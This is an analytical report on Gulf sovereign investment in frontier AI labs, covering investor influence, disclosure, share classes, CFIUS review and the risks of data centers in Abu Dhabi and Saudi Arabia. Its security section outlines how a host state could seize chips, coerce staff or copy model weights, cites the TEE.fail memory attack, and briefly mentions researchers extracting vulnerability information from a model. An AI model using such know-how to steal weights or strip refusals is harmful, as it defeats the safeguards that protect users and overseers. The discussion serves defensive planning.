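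The trouble with MGX as an investor is that it also has interests in computing capacity, which give it reasons to care where a lab rents its machines. Varghese reports that MGX and its partners have bought Aligned Data Centers and committed another $5 billion to expand it. MGX is also developing up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France with the French lab Mistral and the state investment bank Bpifrance. It holds a stake in SpaceX, which leases out computing capacity.

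If Anthropic rented a data center in the United States from a company that MGX partly owned, it would be unclear whether Anthropic had broken its own rule. The data center would meet the standard its spokesperson gave WIRED, that the supply chain for frontier AI "should be on American soil". But Amodei's stated worry was about authoritarian governments gaining control of the supply chain, and ownership can give some control wherever the building is. A company with such a rule needs to say whether it covers location, ownership or both.

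OpenAI didn't try to keep investment and data centers separate. It announced Stargate with MGX's backing, then four months later announced plans for a data center in Abu Dhabi. The investment may not have led to the data center, since OpenAI wanted electricity and computing capacity anyway. But OpenAI can't easily have a dispute with MGX without putting the data center and several large customers at risk.

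### Staying free to offend an investor

Amodei's first and last steps are in tension, because the more a lab needs Gulf capital to stay at the frontier, the harder it will be to refuse when a Gulf investor asks for something else. Amodei himself worried that "getting the largest possible amounts" might require giving in on other things. He wanted to see how much Anthropic could get without doing so, which he thought was "likely still many billions".

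There is some evidence that Anthropic kept its freedom. In September 2026, it disclosed that people had used its Claude models for missile and influence projects in the UAE, Iran and Yemen, Al-Monitor reported. It could have left out the UAE to avoid upsetting Abu Dhabi. MGX still bought more shares two months later. But this is only one case, and a report on misuse by customers threatens a ruler much less than, say, a campaign in Washington against chip exports to the UAE.

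Outsiders would struggle to tell whether an investor's money had influenced a company. If an executive decided not to criticize a chip deal because a funding round was about to close, there would usually be no public record of it.

An investor's power over a company depends on how hard it would be to replace in the next funding round. In November 2026, replacing an investor looked easy for Anthropic. OpenAI was in a weaker position. It had just had a record quarter, with $10 billion in revenue, but its operating loss had widened, and Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a part in its next round. Its executives therefore had more reason than Anthropic's to avoid offending those funds.

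Anthropic's position could change as well. If investors lost confidence in AI while Anthropic's computing bills were coming due, most ordinary funds would pull back at once, and state funds that can wait decades for a return might be among the few still willing to buy. Anthropic has so far promised to hold firm only in good times, and a downturn like this would be the real test of that promise. Gulf money might not be available then either. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) argues that the region's technology alliance with Washington could become a source of "acute vulnerability", and a government at war may want its savings at home.

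Investors from democracies can cause trouble too. Amazon has put about $8 billion into Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more. Fortune (2026) describes media reports that Amazon's researchers found a way to get information about software vulnerabilities out of one of Anthropic's models and took it to the White House, which led to export controls on Anthropic. Amazon may simply have been alarmed, and some reports suggest that it told Anthropic first, but it also owns part of a competitor. A lab that refused all Gulf money and relied more on Amazon would have exchanged one powerful investor with its own interests for another, although Amazon can't use secret police against people as an authoritarian state can.

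### How much the rulers gain

When a state buys shares in an AI company, it pays about what other investors would have paid. If the price is fair, the state can expect to do about as well as it would have done with a similar investment elsewhere, such as OpenAI. The deal makes the rulers richer only by the difference between those two returns, which is probably much smaller than $20 billion and could be negative.

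Amodei couldn't rely much on this argument, because he thought AI was "likely to be the most powerful technology in the world". Someone who believes that should expect the owners of a leading lab to become much richer. MGX's gain surprised many people in the markets, but it was close to what one would expect from Anthropic's own view of the future.

An extra $20 billion is unlikely to change how Abu Dhabi treats dissidents, because it was already rich enough to pay for whatever police and surveillance it wanted. The gain is still large even for Abu Dhabi. Mubadala, one of its state funds, invested Dh119 billion (about $32 billion) in 2024, according to a headline in Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. Anthropic also doesn't plan to pay dividends, as Mowshowitz notes, so MGX gets cash only when it sells its shares.

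The gain matters more for Abu Dhabi's place in the AI industry than for its wealth. A famous success makes it easier for a fund to raise money and get into the next deal, and MGX's first fund had already closed $4 billion above its target. The success also has diplomatic uses. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the listing came while a UAE delegation was in the United States to build closer ties with American companies. If Abu Dhabi puts its profits into more labs and data centers, labs will find Abu Dhabi harder to avoid. For anyone who shares Amodei's concern about the supply chain, this is a bigger worry than dictators getting richer.

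The best reply is that the emirate could have gained much the same position through Anthropic's rivals. It had already invested in them, and they had fewer objections to building in the Gulf.

### The charge of a double standard

Critics noticed a conflict between Anthropic's public arguments and who its shareholders were. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compared the memo with an earlier statement by Amodei that democracies must be able to "set the terms" on which powerful AI arrives, partly to prevent human rights abuses in authoritarian countries.

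The double standard that Biddle alleges in The Intercept is partly about disclosure. In its May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic accuses China's government of using AI to censor speech, repress dissidents, hack foreign governments and companies, and strengthen its army, but doesn't mention its own shareholder in Abu Dhabi, which Biddle calls a "repressive and authoritarian monarchy". He adds that Anthropic seldom acknowledges this shareholder publicly, and concludes that the company is as "ethically flexible" as its competitors.

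Amodei had already answered this kind of criticism in the memo. He wrote that a company can consistently ask for a rule against doing something and then, if the rule fails and everyone else does it, reluctantly do it too. The general point is right. A person who wants higher taxes isn't a hypocrite for paying only what the law requires, because one person's extra payment wouldn't achieve what the tax would.

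But the answer doesn't fit this case very well. Anthropic had asked for a rule on large data centers in the Gulf, not on Gulf investment, and it didn't build data centers there but took Gulf money as a partial substitute. Applied literally, Amodei's principle would have excused the data centers as well, so it can't explain why he accepted only the money. The distinction between money and infrastructure does explain it. That distinction is also his better answer to The Decoder, because a minority shareholder with little formal power doesn't set the terms for AI.

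Biddle's complaint about disclosure still stands. Anthropic's arguments about authoritarian AI support policies that would affect its competitors and customers, so readers have good reason to ask who owns the company. Anthropic could have told them in one sentence of the policy paper. Neither the paper's focus on China nor earlier news coverage of MGX's stake is a good reason to leave it out, especially since a company that thinks the investment is defensible should be willing to defend it in the same document. OpenAI deserves the same criticism when it warns about China without mentioning MGX.

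### Whether Anthropic needed the money

Outsiders can use Anthropic's prospectus to check the memo's claim that Gulf capital was important. At the end of June 2026, the company still held about $132 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

Most of that capital was new. According to Parekh's analysis of the filing, *AI* (2026), financing brought in $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, so Anthropic had raised only about $30 billion before then. The business had also changed. Its spending on computing and infrastructure fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, shortly before the memo, to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Its operations used $1.5 billion of cash in the first half of 2025 and generated $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

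The filing doesn't show how much money came from the Gulf. If MGX and QIA had supplied, for example, a fifth of the two rounds in 2026, they would have invested $19 billion. Without that money, and with no other investor replacing it, Anthropic would still have had more than $112 billion.

Cash that a company hasn't spent may still be useful. A supplier that is building data centers for one customer wants to know that the customer can pay even in a bad year, so a large balance helps a lab get capacity. Anthropic's computing commitments total $800 billion, including about $161 billion in leases for Google's chips and $115 billion with Google Cloud. Its cash at the end of June would cover only about a sixth of that total, and Mowshowitz expects it to need still more computing than it has committed to.

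The figures support the memo as a judgment made in July 2025, when Anthropic was small, was losing money and couldn't have known that its revenue would grow about fourteenfold within a year. They give much less support to Anthropic's decision to take more Gulf money in May 2026, and very little to its decision to do so again at the listing in November, when it also raised $26 billion in a private placement. By then it was much harder to argue that Anthropic needed the money.

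A defender could answer that turning away an existing investor at the listing would have publicly insulted it for no benefit, and that a company with such large commitments should keep every source of capital open. That is a reasonable business argument, but Amodei gave his staff a different one, that Anthropic had little choice.

People disagree more deeply about what the money is for. Amodei assumed that Anthropic should stay at the frontier. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the core of the company's plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. People who think the world is safer with Anthropic among the leaders will accept some unpleasant investors to keep it there. Those who see the race itself as the main danger think more capital makes things worse, whoever supplies it.

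### What a board should ask first

A company can stop serving a customer, but it usually can't make a shareholder sell. A board therefore needs to ask the difficult questions before it takes the money:

1. What would we do without this investment? Management should present a plan that leaves it out, showing which computing contracts the company would cut or delay and what price other investors would pay. If the plan looks tolerable, the board can't claim necessity.
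2. Could we fund the next round if this investor stayed out? The board should set a limit on how much of any round can come from one state, counting all its funds together. ATIC and MGX have different names but the same government behind them.
3. What else does this state want from us? The board should see every pending deal with the state's companies and agencies, and any position the lab is taking on chip exports to it. Different people should negotiate the investment, and it shouldn't close in the same week as a data center or government contract.
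4. Which requests will we refuse? "Hold firm" is too vague to enforce. The board should write down the specific things it won't agree to, such as training models in the country or renting from data centers the investor owns, and tell the investor before signing.
5. Would we apply this decision to a similar state? A board that accepts Abu Dhabi and refuses Riyadh should be able to say why. It also needs a position on GIC, the Singaporean state fund that invested early in Anthropic, because V-Dem counts Singapore as an autocracy.
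6. Who is behind the other investors? Hussain Sajwani, Damac's founder, holds part of his Anthropic stake through a fund run by the American firm Lightspeed, according to Forbes figures in Gulf News. State money can arrive the same way, so the board should ask large venture funds whose money they are investing.
7. Will we disclose it ourselves? The company should name the investor in any policy paper or testimony about authoritarian states. If executives would rather not, the board should find out why before it approves the deal.

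Once a lab lists its shares, it can't choose who buys them on the exchange. The board can still apply these questions to private placements, loans and large allocations in a share sale, where the company has a say in who takes part.

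## Limiting what a state investor can influence or learn

Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would take Gulf money only as a "purely financial" investment. The phrase has no fixed legal meaning, so the contract has to define it. A purely financial investor shares in the company's profits, can sell its shares for a gain and sees the same accounts as other shareholders, but has no say in what the company does and doesn't learn how the company's technology works. Large investors in private companies often negotiate further rights, so a lab has to identify those rights and exclude them from the contract.

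### What the contract has to rule out

Voting power is the easiest kind of influence to limit. The lab can sell the fund non-voting shares, or the fund can promise to cast its votes in the same proportions as other shareholders. Either way, the contract should limit how much the state may own through all its funds together, and it should cover resale. At Anthropic, non-voting shares generally become voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If one Abu Dhabi fund held such shares, the contract would have to treat every other fund of that government as affiliated, so that a sale between them would not give the government votes.

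The contract should bar the fund from nominating a board director or sending an observer, who attends meetings without voting. At a frontier lab, an observer could learn nearly as much as a director, since board papers may cover unreleased models and security failures.

Vetoes are harder to limit, because a small shareholder can reasonably ask for some protection against a large one. Under the US rules on foreign investment (eCFR, *§ 800.208 Control*), an investor doesn't gain control merely because it can block a sale of substantially all the company's assets, a voluntary bankruptcy, contracts with majority investors, or changes to the rights of its own class of shares. A purely financial contract can include these vetoes and no others. The regulation treats other powers as control, such as deciding budgets, major contracts, new lines of business, the location of research facilities or the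 choice of senior managers.

An information clause should limit a state fund to financial reports and rule out technical briefings, data center tours and early access to models. Since Anthropic's listing, US securities rules have also generally barred the company from privately giving one shareholder market-moving news unless that shareholder agrees to keep it confidential. But withholding information from a state fund is much safer than relying on its promise not to share it with its own government, because the lab could hardly detect a breach and the government could order one.

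A contract can only partly control commercial side deals. The two sides can declare that the investment doesn't depend on any other transaction, ban private side letters and show the board every pending deal with the state's companies. These clauses address written links between deals, but they do little when a negotiator knows that the same officials will decide on both the investment and a data center lease.

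No contract clause can remove the "soft power" that Amodei saw in a lab's hope of getting more money from an investor. Refusing the fund a guaranteed place in later rounds doesn't help much, because the lab may still want it to take part. It is better to have the fund commit now to later payments, on fixed dates or when the lab meets objective milestones, so that it can't withhold them over a disagreement. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the chip company AMD committed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as deliveries and deployment of its chips reach set milestones. After the last committed payment, though, the lab may start hoping for further investment.

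### Votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, sets out five classes of shares:

- Class A shares are the ordinary shares that the public can buy, with one vote each.
- Class N shares have the same claim on profits but no votes, except where the law requires them. Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google hold most of them.
- Class F is a single share that belongs to a company owned by the seven founders. It carries 50.1% of the general vote.
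- Class T is a single share that belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. It elects a majority of the board.
- Class E shares go to employees other than the founders and carry votes only on certain limited matters.

Classes F, T and E have no claim on profits. The general vote fills three of the seven board seats, and the trust fills the other four.

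A state fund that owned 2% of Anthropic's Class A shares would have about 1% of the general vote, because all Class A shares together have 49.9% of it. Its share of the profits would be at most about 1.3%, because Class A makes up at most about two-thirds of the company. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company, Google owns 13.4%, and Anthropic has put about another 5% into its own Public Benefit Fund, all in Class N shares.

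The fund has less power than even 1% of the votes suggests. If every Class A shareholder voted against the founders, the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. The prospectus warns buyers that they generally "will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes two situations in which the fund's votes would count for more. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders lose those votes once fewer than three of them have remained in their company for 90 days.

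| Situation | The fund's weight in the general vote | Could it change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| The founders agree | About 1% | No |
| The founders are deadlocked | In effect 2% | Only in a close vote |
| The founders' share has lapsed | 2% | Only in a close vote |

In all three cases the trust still elects four directors. Existing trustees choose new trustees, so a shareholder can't gain influence over the trust by buying more stock. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, but that doesn't help an outside investor either.

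### What CFIUS reviews

CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, looks at the rights an investor gets as well as the size of its stake. A review has several steps:

1. CFIUS determines whether the deal gives a foreign investor control of a US business. In the regulation's own examples, 7% of the votes plus the right to end important contracts is control, and so is 9% plus a veto over firing senior executives. A 20% stake is not, if the investor has signed an irrevocable agreement to stay passive.
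2. If there is no control, CFIUS can still review a "covered investment" in a business that works with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. According to FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, the investor must get at least one of three things: nonpublic technical information; a board seat, observer seat or right to nominate a director; or involvement, beyond voting its shares, in important decisions about the technology, data or infrastructure. There is no minimum stake. Certain investors from a few close allies, such as the United Kingdom, are exempt from this category.
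3. The parties work out whether they must file. If so, they file at least 30 days before closing. Otherwise filing is voluntary, though CFIUS can open a review of a covered deal on its own initiative.
4. CFIUS has 30 days to assess a short filing, known as a declaration. A full notice starts a 45-day review, which can lead to a 45-day investigation and then a presidential decision within 15 days.
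5. CFIUS clears the deal, negotiates conditions or refers it to the president.

eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* describes two situations in which the parties must file. One applies specifically to state investors. eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* sets its thresholds: the investor acquires at least 25% of the votes in the US business, and a single foreign state holds at least 49% of the votes in the investor. For a fund that a general partner runs, the 49% applies to the state's interest in that partner.

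An Abu Dhabi state fund would easily meet the 49% test but fall far short of a 25% stake in a leading lab. At Anthropic's valuation in May 2026, a quarter of the company would have cost about $240 billion, almost five times the size of MGX's first fund. The rule can apply when a state takes over a small technology company, but it has almost no effect on frontier labs' funding rounds.

The other mandatory filing rule matters more to them. It applies if the business makes a critical technology that it would need US permission to export to the investor, and the deal either gives the investor control or counts as a covered investment. A single observer seat can be enough to make a deal a covered investment. One exemption covers technology that qualifies for certain license exceptions, including one for Country Group A:5, which the UAE joined in July 2026. An Abu Dhabi fund may therefore avoid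 some filings that a Qatari fund would have to make.

### What counts as sensitive information

eCFR's *§ 800.215 Critical technologies* covers weapons, certain nuclear and biological items, and many of the goods, software and technologies that US export rules control. Whether a lab's model counts as a critical technology therefore depends on how those rules classify it, and even an extremely capable model may not count. The lab may still fall under CFIUS if it stores Americans' health or financial details.

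The definition of technical information has the same gap. The rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, covers nonpublic knowledge needed to design, develop, test or produce a critical technology, including methods and processes. It also covers nonpublic knowledge about the design, location, operation or vulnerabilities of critical infrastructure. It doesn't cover financial results. If export rules don't control a lab's training method, the method may fall outside the definition even though it is one of the company's most valuable secrets.

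A company may also tell a foreign fund that it has finished a prototype, as long as it leaves out the technical details. This is harmless for most products, but a government that learned months early that a lab had trained a much stronger model could change its military plans or its own AI spending. A lab's contract should therefore protect all unpublished technical work, including the existence of unreleased models.

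A state can also invest through an American venture fund. eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds* doesn't count this as a covered investment if the fund's manager isn't foreign and has sole control, and the state gets no technical information, board rights or say in investment decisions. The state may still sit on the fund's advisory board. This rule is reasonable if the manager keeps its investors out of the lab's affairs, but the lab may not know that the state has invested.

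A small stake with no special rights generally falls outside CFIUS's authority, so a lab that strictly limits a state fund's rights by contract may also remove the government's reason to check the investment. The lab then must make sure on its own that the fund keeps its promises.

### Conditions and the planned fast track

When CFIUS has authority, its conditions can do more than a private contract. They commonly keep the investor's staff away from particular technology or sites, require a government-approved security officer, and make the company pay for outside audits. The US government can also demand changes in an investor's other relationships. According to CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025), Abu Dhabi's G42 had to cut ties with the Chinese company Huawei and sign a national security agreement to get a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft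 cleared. Microsoft was the investor in that case, but few labs could have obtained such terms from G42 on their own.

Martin (2026) writes in *Gulf funds may be getting their wish for fast-track US deals* that Gulf funds have complained about CFIUS and asked President Trump to make it easier for them to buy US companies. In February 2025, Trump ordered a faster process for investors from allied and partner countries, and the Treasury announced the resulting Known Investor Program that May (Gibson Dunn, 2026). The program would collect information about investors before they file on a particular deal. The law firm Pillsbury notes that Trump's order includes sovereign wealth funds but requires investors to avoid partnering with foreign adversaries of the US.

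The program isn't running yet. The Treasury asked for public comments on its design in February 2026, according to Sidley's *U.S. Treasury Publishes Its Proposal for a “Fast Track” CFIUS Known Investor* (2026). Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* that an official now expects it to start in 2027.

The case for vetting a fund in advance is that CFIUS needn't examine its ownership from scratch every time it invests. The main risk is that an investor from a friendly country can have partners from an unfriendly one. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, gives the example of a German drug company that CFIUS flagged because a Chinese investment firm owned it. CFIUS would also still need to review the terms of each deal, which might include an observer seat. Quick clearance would make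 Gulf money more attractive in a hurried funding round, when a lab may be least willing to argue over terms.

### Influence without votes

G42's planned investment in the American chip designer Cerebras shows that voting rights can matter little. G42 had agreed to buy $335 million of shares and accounted for 87% of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024. NBC Miami's *AI chipmaker Cerebras announces CFIUS clearance, a key step toward IPO* reports that the companies notified CFIUS and then switched to non-voting shares, which they believed were outside its jurisdiction. The review still delayed Cerebras's listing, and CFIUS cleared the purchase at the end of March 2025.

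The switch took away G42's votes, but G42 remained Cerebras's most important customer. Cerebras (2026) later planned a share structure in which one class, with 20 votes per share, would carry about 99.2% of all votes. An investor with 2% of the one-vote shares would have less than 0.02% of all votes. But the company's executives would still listen to that investor if it also supplied most of the company's revenue.

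Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic. Their shares carry no general vote, but Anthropic depends on both companies for computing. Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts give them rights their shares don't, such as those that apply if Anthropic fails to pay rent. The contracts contain no evidence that a supplier has used such rights to pressure Anthropic. A state fund that owned a lab's data centers could have similar leverage.

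A state investor also has leverage if a lab wants its money in the next funding round. For example, a lab might plan to raise $25 billion, including $5 billion from one state. If the state withdraws and the lab has to cut its share price by 5% to attract other buyers, it must sell shares that would have been worth about $26.3 billion at the old price. Existing shareholders lose about $1.3 billion, which a large lab can bear. But if no other buyers appear, the lab is $5 billion short and may have to cancel computing orders.

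Anthropic has some protection for now because it can meet its commitments for the next year without a new investor. It expected to keep about $117 billion from its November share sales, and about $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 30.

A lab can at least make this kind of influence easier to see. It could record every request from a state investor that goes beyond the contract, along with the company's answer, and give the record to directors who don't work on fundraising. At Anthropic, the directors the trust elects would be the obvious choice. The record wouldn't reveal whether executives had changed their behavior before anyone asked, but it would show whether requests became more frequent or more successful as a funding round approached.

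### OpenAI and xAI

Shareholders' votes matter little at OpenAI too. When the company restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the business. xAI belongs to SpaceX, which Elon Musk has long controlled through shares with extra votes. MGX is therefore unlikely to outvote the people running any of the three labs.

Much less is public about what OpenAI and xAI let MGX see, attend or veto. Anthropic's share classes don't fully show what its investors can do either, since an investor can have rights under a separate agreement. CFIUS has a clearer basis for reviewing investments in SpaceX, xAI's parent, because US law tightly controls its rocket technology. A Gulf fund that wanted an observer seat at SpaceX would almost certainly have to file with CFIUS first. At OpenAI, the same seat might require a filing only if export rules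 controlled the company's technology.

Strict share terms would do little to reduce the pressure that could come from OpenAI's data center project and customers in Abu Dhabi. All three labs could answer many of the open questions, without disclosing anything about their technology, by publishing a list of each state investor's rights and other contracts with the company.

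## Deciding whether to build data centers in an authoritarian state

A state that hosts a lab's data center has much more power over the lab than a shareholder does, because it controls the land, the electricity supply and the police. OpenAI accepted this risk with Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi. xAI has agreed to a similar project in Saudi Arabia, and Microsoft has worked closely with Abu Dhabi's G42 since 2024.

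### Stargate UAE

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, the first Stargate site outside the United States. The cluster will be part of the 5-gigawatt UAE–US AI Campus. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reports that G42 was also in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and AMD, among others, about using the campus.

G42's subsidiary Khazna is building the data center. G42 pays for the buildings, while OpenAI and Oracle will operate the site, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. Nvidia supplies GB300 systems and Cisco supplies the networking equipment, Converge Digest reports. OpenAI did not say in its announcement who will own the chips, which are the most expensive part.

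Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, which owns the building that houses OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's landlord is therefore controlled by an official who might one day want something from those servers.

Many of the users will be local. OpenAI promised to make ChatGPT available across the UAE and to help the government use its tools in energy, healthcare and education. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. OpenAI also hopes to serve people within 2,000 miles, an area with as much as half the world's population.

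Very little of this capacity exists yet. In December 2026, Khazna announced that it had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). Telecompaper reports in *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* that the site is only now entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and computers before regular use. In October 2025, G42 expected to complete the full gigawatt in three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). The other 4 gigawatts of the campus are still only planned, and the war with Iran has changed the plan.

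### What 200 megawatts amounts to

The first phase is small next to the largest American clusters, but it would still be a powerful computer in a government's hands. A rough count of the chips takes three steps:

1. Assume that all 200 megawatts go to computing equipment, with the power for cooling on top.
2. Estimate the power per chip. Saudi Arabia's Humain plans to run about 6,000 Nvidia B300 chips on 14 megawatts, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). That is about 2.3 kilowatts each, including a share of the other equipment. The GB300 systems in Abu Dhabi use the same generation of chip.
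3. Divide 200,000 kilowatts by 2.3. The result is about 86,000 chips.

If a fifth of the 200 megawatts went to cooling instead, the number of chips would fall to about 69,000. Based on Humain's figures, the site could hold about 60,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips, though each would be more powerful. As a check, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* gives 50,000 Blackwell chips for each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. The first phase in Abu Dhabi would therefore hold slightly fewer chips than two Abilene buildings.

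Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates how much power the biggest American sites could already use for computing in November 2026:

| Site | Power for computing | Multiple of Stargate UAE's first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 200 MW, in testing | 1 |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 824 MW | 4.1 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceX's xAI) | 946 MW | 4.7 |
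| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 5.2 |

Another Epoch AI page lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts, which would make it more than six times as large as the Abu Dhabi site.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the Memphis cluster's computing power at about 1.1 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. At the same ratio of computing power to electricity, a 200-megawatt site would equal about 235,000 H100s. Each H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. Running for 90 days at 40% of top speed, they would do about 7 × 10^26 operations, some 35 times the usual estimate for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. A government that took over the site couldn't match the leading labs, but with good researchers it could train a serious model of its own.

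The same proportions give a rough price. The whole gigawatt costs about $30 billion, so the first phase is worth around $6 billion.

### Microsoft in Abu Dhabi and xAI in Saudi Arabia

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, which had to cut its ties with Huawei to get the investment. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. In November 2025 Microsoft said it would spend $15.2 billion in the UAE from 2023 to 2029, and it announced another 200 megawatts of data center capacity with Khazna.

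A board seat lets Microsoft see more of its host's plans than an ordinary tenant could. Microsoft also has a financial interest in G42's success, which would be awkward if it found that G42 had broken a promise. Microsoft could withstand a dispute better than OpenAI could, because most of Microsoft's income has nothing to do with Abu Dhabi.

xAI announced a 500-megawatt data center with Humain in November 2025. Elon Musk said the first phase would be 50 megawatts, according to Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). The agreement also covers use of xAI's Grok models throughout the country, and Humain plans to build Grok into software for government and private customers, as Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* reports. xAI would therefore depend on the Saudi state for both computing and customers, much as OpenAI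 does in Abu Dhabi.

Neither company appears to have announced that any of the xAI site is running. In October 2026, Humain set aside 50 megawatts of new Nvidia capacity for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The size matches xAI's first phase, but the customer could be someone else. The target date is June 2027, and the parties still have to sign final agreements.

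Humain has partners besides xAI. It agreed with Nvidia and Amazon to put 150,000 chips in Riyadh (Fortune, 2025). It has also started on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). A host with several American tenants can do without one of them, so xAI would have less bargaining power in Saudi Arabia than its size suggests.

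### What the host can do

The host's crudest option is to seize the chips. A lab could not physically stop soldiers from taking over a building in Abu Dhabi. The lab could cut off software access, and Nvidia could refuse repairs and spare parts. The cluster would then gradually deteriorate, but it might run for many months first. The UAE would also lose access to new American chips, which is a strong deterrent in normal times but weakest if relations with Washington have already collapsed, when seizure is most likely.

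Cutting the electricity is easier to do and much easier to deny. The government could blame a grid fault or delay a permit for backup generators. A lab can move users' requests to another site within minutes if it has spare capacity there. Otherwise, it has to turn customers away or slow its research, and the government knows this when it asks the lab for something.

The state can also coerce technicians, who replace parts and can reach machines that remote staff can't. It can threaten them with prison or deportation, threaten their families, and order them not to tell their employer. Their embassy gives American citizens more protection, but the police can still detain them.

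Copying the model weights would do the most lasting damage, because the lab couldn't get them back and might never find out. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone. With a copy, the state could run the model without the lab's monitoring, train it to stop refusing harmful requests, or trade it to another government. Running the model for a large number of users takes many chips, which the state would already have on its soil, while a thief who copied the weights from a server in Texas would have to find them first.

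A lab that builds nothing in the Gulf can face the same risk if a cloud company serves its models from servers there. Its contract with that company should therefore list the countries where the weights may be stored.

### What each safeguard would stop

When American companies operate the data center, OpenAI and Oracle staff, not G42's, decide who gets an account, what software runs and when to shut the system down. This prevents G42's employees from quietly misusing the system. It also limits what the state gains from seizing the building, if the operators can erase the weights remotely within minutes. American operation doesn't protect the power supply or shield Oracle's local employees from government orders. The lab should rehearse the remote erasure, because the state could cut the network connection before sending anyone in.

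Encryption protects weights on a stolen drive. The lab can keep the keys in the United States and release them only to machines that prove they are running approved software. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, so they are hardest to protect on a running machine in a building that someone else controls. Newer chips can also keep data encrypted in memory, but in October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere published an attack called TEE.fail that gets around this. They attached a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors. The GB300 uses a different processor, so the attack doesn't apply directly, but the host of a data center has years of physical access to find one that works.

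Access control can make copying a model's weights over the network slow and easy to notice. A 700-word answer takes up about 4 kilobytes, so a terabyte of weights is as much data as 250 million answers. If a site normally sends out a million answers an hour and the lab caps its outgoing traffic at that level, a thief would need more than ten days to copy the weights, even using the whole connection. The cap is harder to keep low if the site also produces images and video, and it doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

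Vetting staff helps protect against planted agents and bribery, especially if two people have to be present whenever someone opens a machine. American agencies can check an American technician's history fairly well, but they know much less about a migrant worker whose previous jobs were in three other countries. A lab also can't learn from vetting how a loyal employee will behave after the police threaten his family.

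Inspections are best at catching people removing chips. Nvidia's GB300 racks hold 72 chips each, so inspectors would have only about 1,200 racks to count in the first phase. Each rack weighs more than a ton, while smaller servers, such as the B300 machines Humain has ordered, are easier to move. Even a perfect count would not detect copied model weights or a security agency using an approved account. Inspectors also need visas and permission to enter, which the host can delay.

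Limits on who may rent data center capacity keep out a Chinese company that applies under its own name, and checks on owners and payments will catch some front companies. Neither will catch a permitted customer who passes a model's answers to a barred company. Nor do they restrain the host state's own police and army unless the contract excludes them by name. A lab should settle whether the contract will do so before construction, while it can still withdraw.

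A lab can reduce what a thief would gain by running only older models in the country. If it keeps its newest weights at home for a year, the host can steal only a model that rivals have probably overtaken. The lab's latest training methods also stay off the site, provided it doesn't train there. This is the most reliable protection against the worst loss because it doesn't depend on anyone in Abu Dhabi behaving well. But the state could still use an older model to sort intercepted messages, and it could still seize the chips.

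It would also disappoint the host, which wants the best models, though local users could still reach the newest ones over the network. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel by fiber from Abu Dhabi to Virginia and back, which hardly matters when an answer takes several seconds. The delay matters more for live conversation and for controlling machines. The government asking for the data center also writes the country's data laws, and laws that require data to stay inside its borders are a bigger obstacle than distance.

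### The case for building

Cheap power is one of the weaker arguments for building in the Gulf, though it is the most familiar. A 200-megawatt site running all year uses about 1.75 billion kilowatt-hours, so a price 3 cents lower per kilowatt-hour would save about $53 million a year. That is about 4% of the $1.2 billion annual cost of the site, if its $6 billion total is spread over five years.

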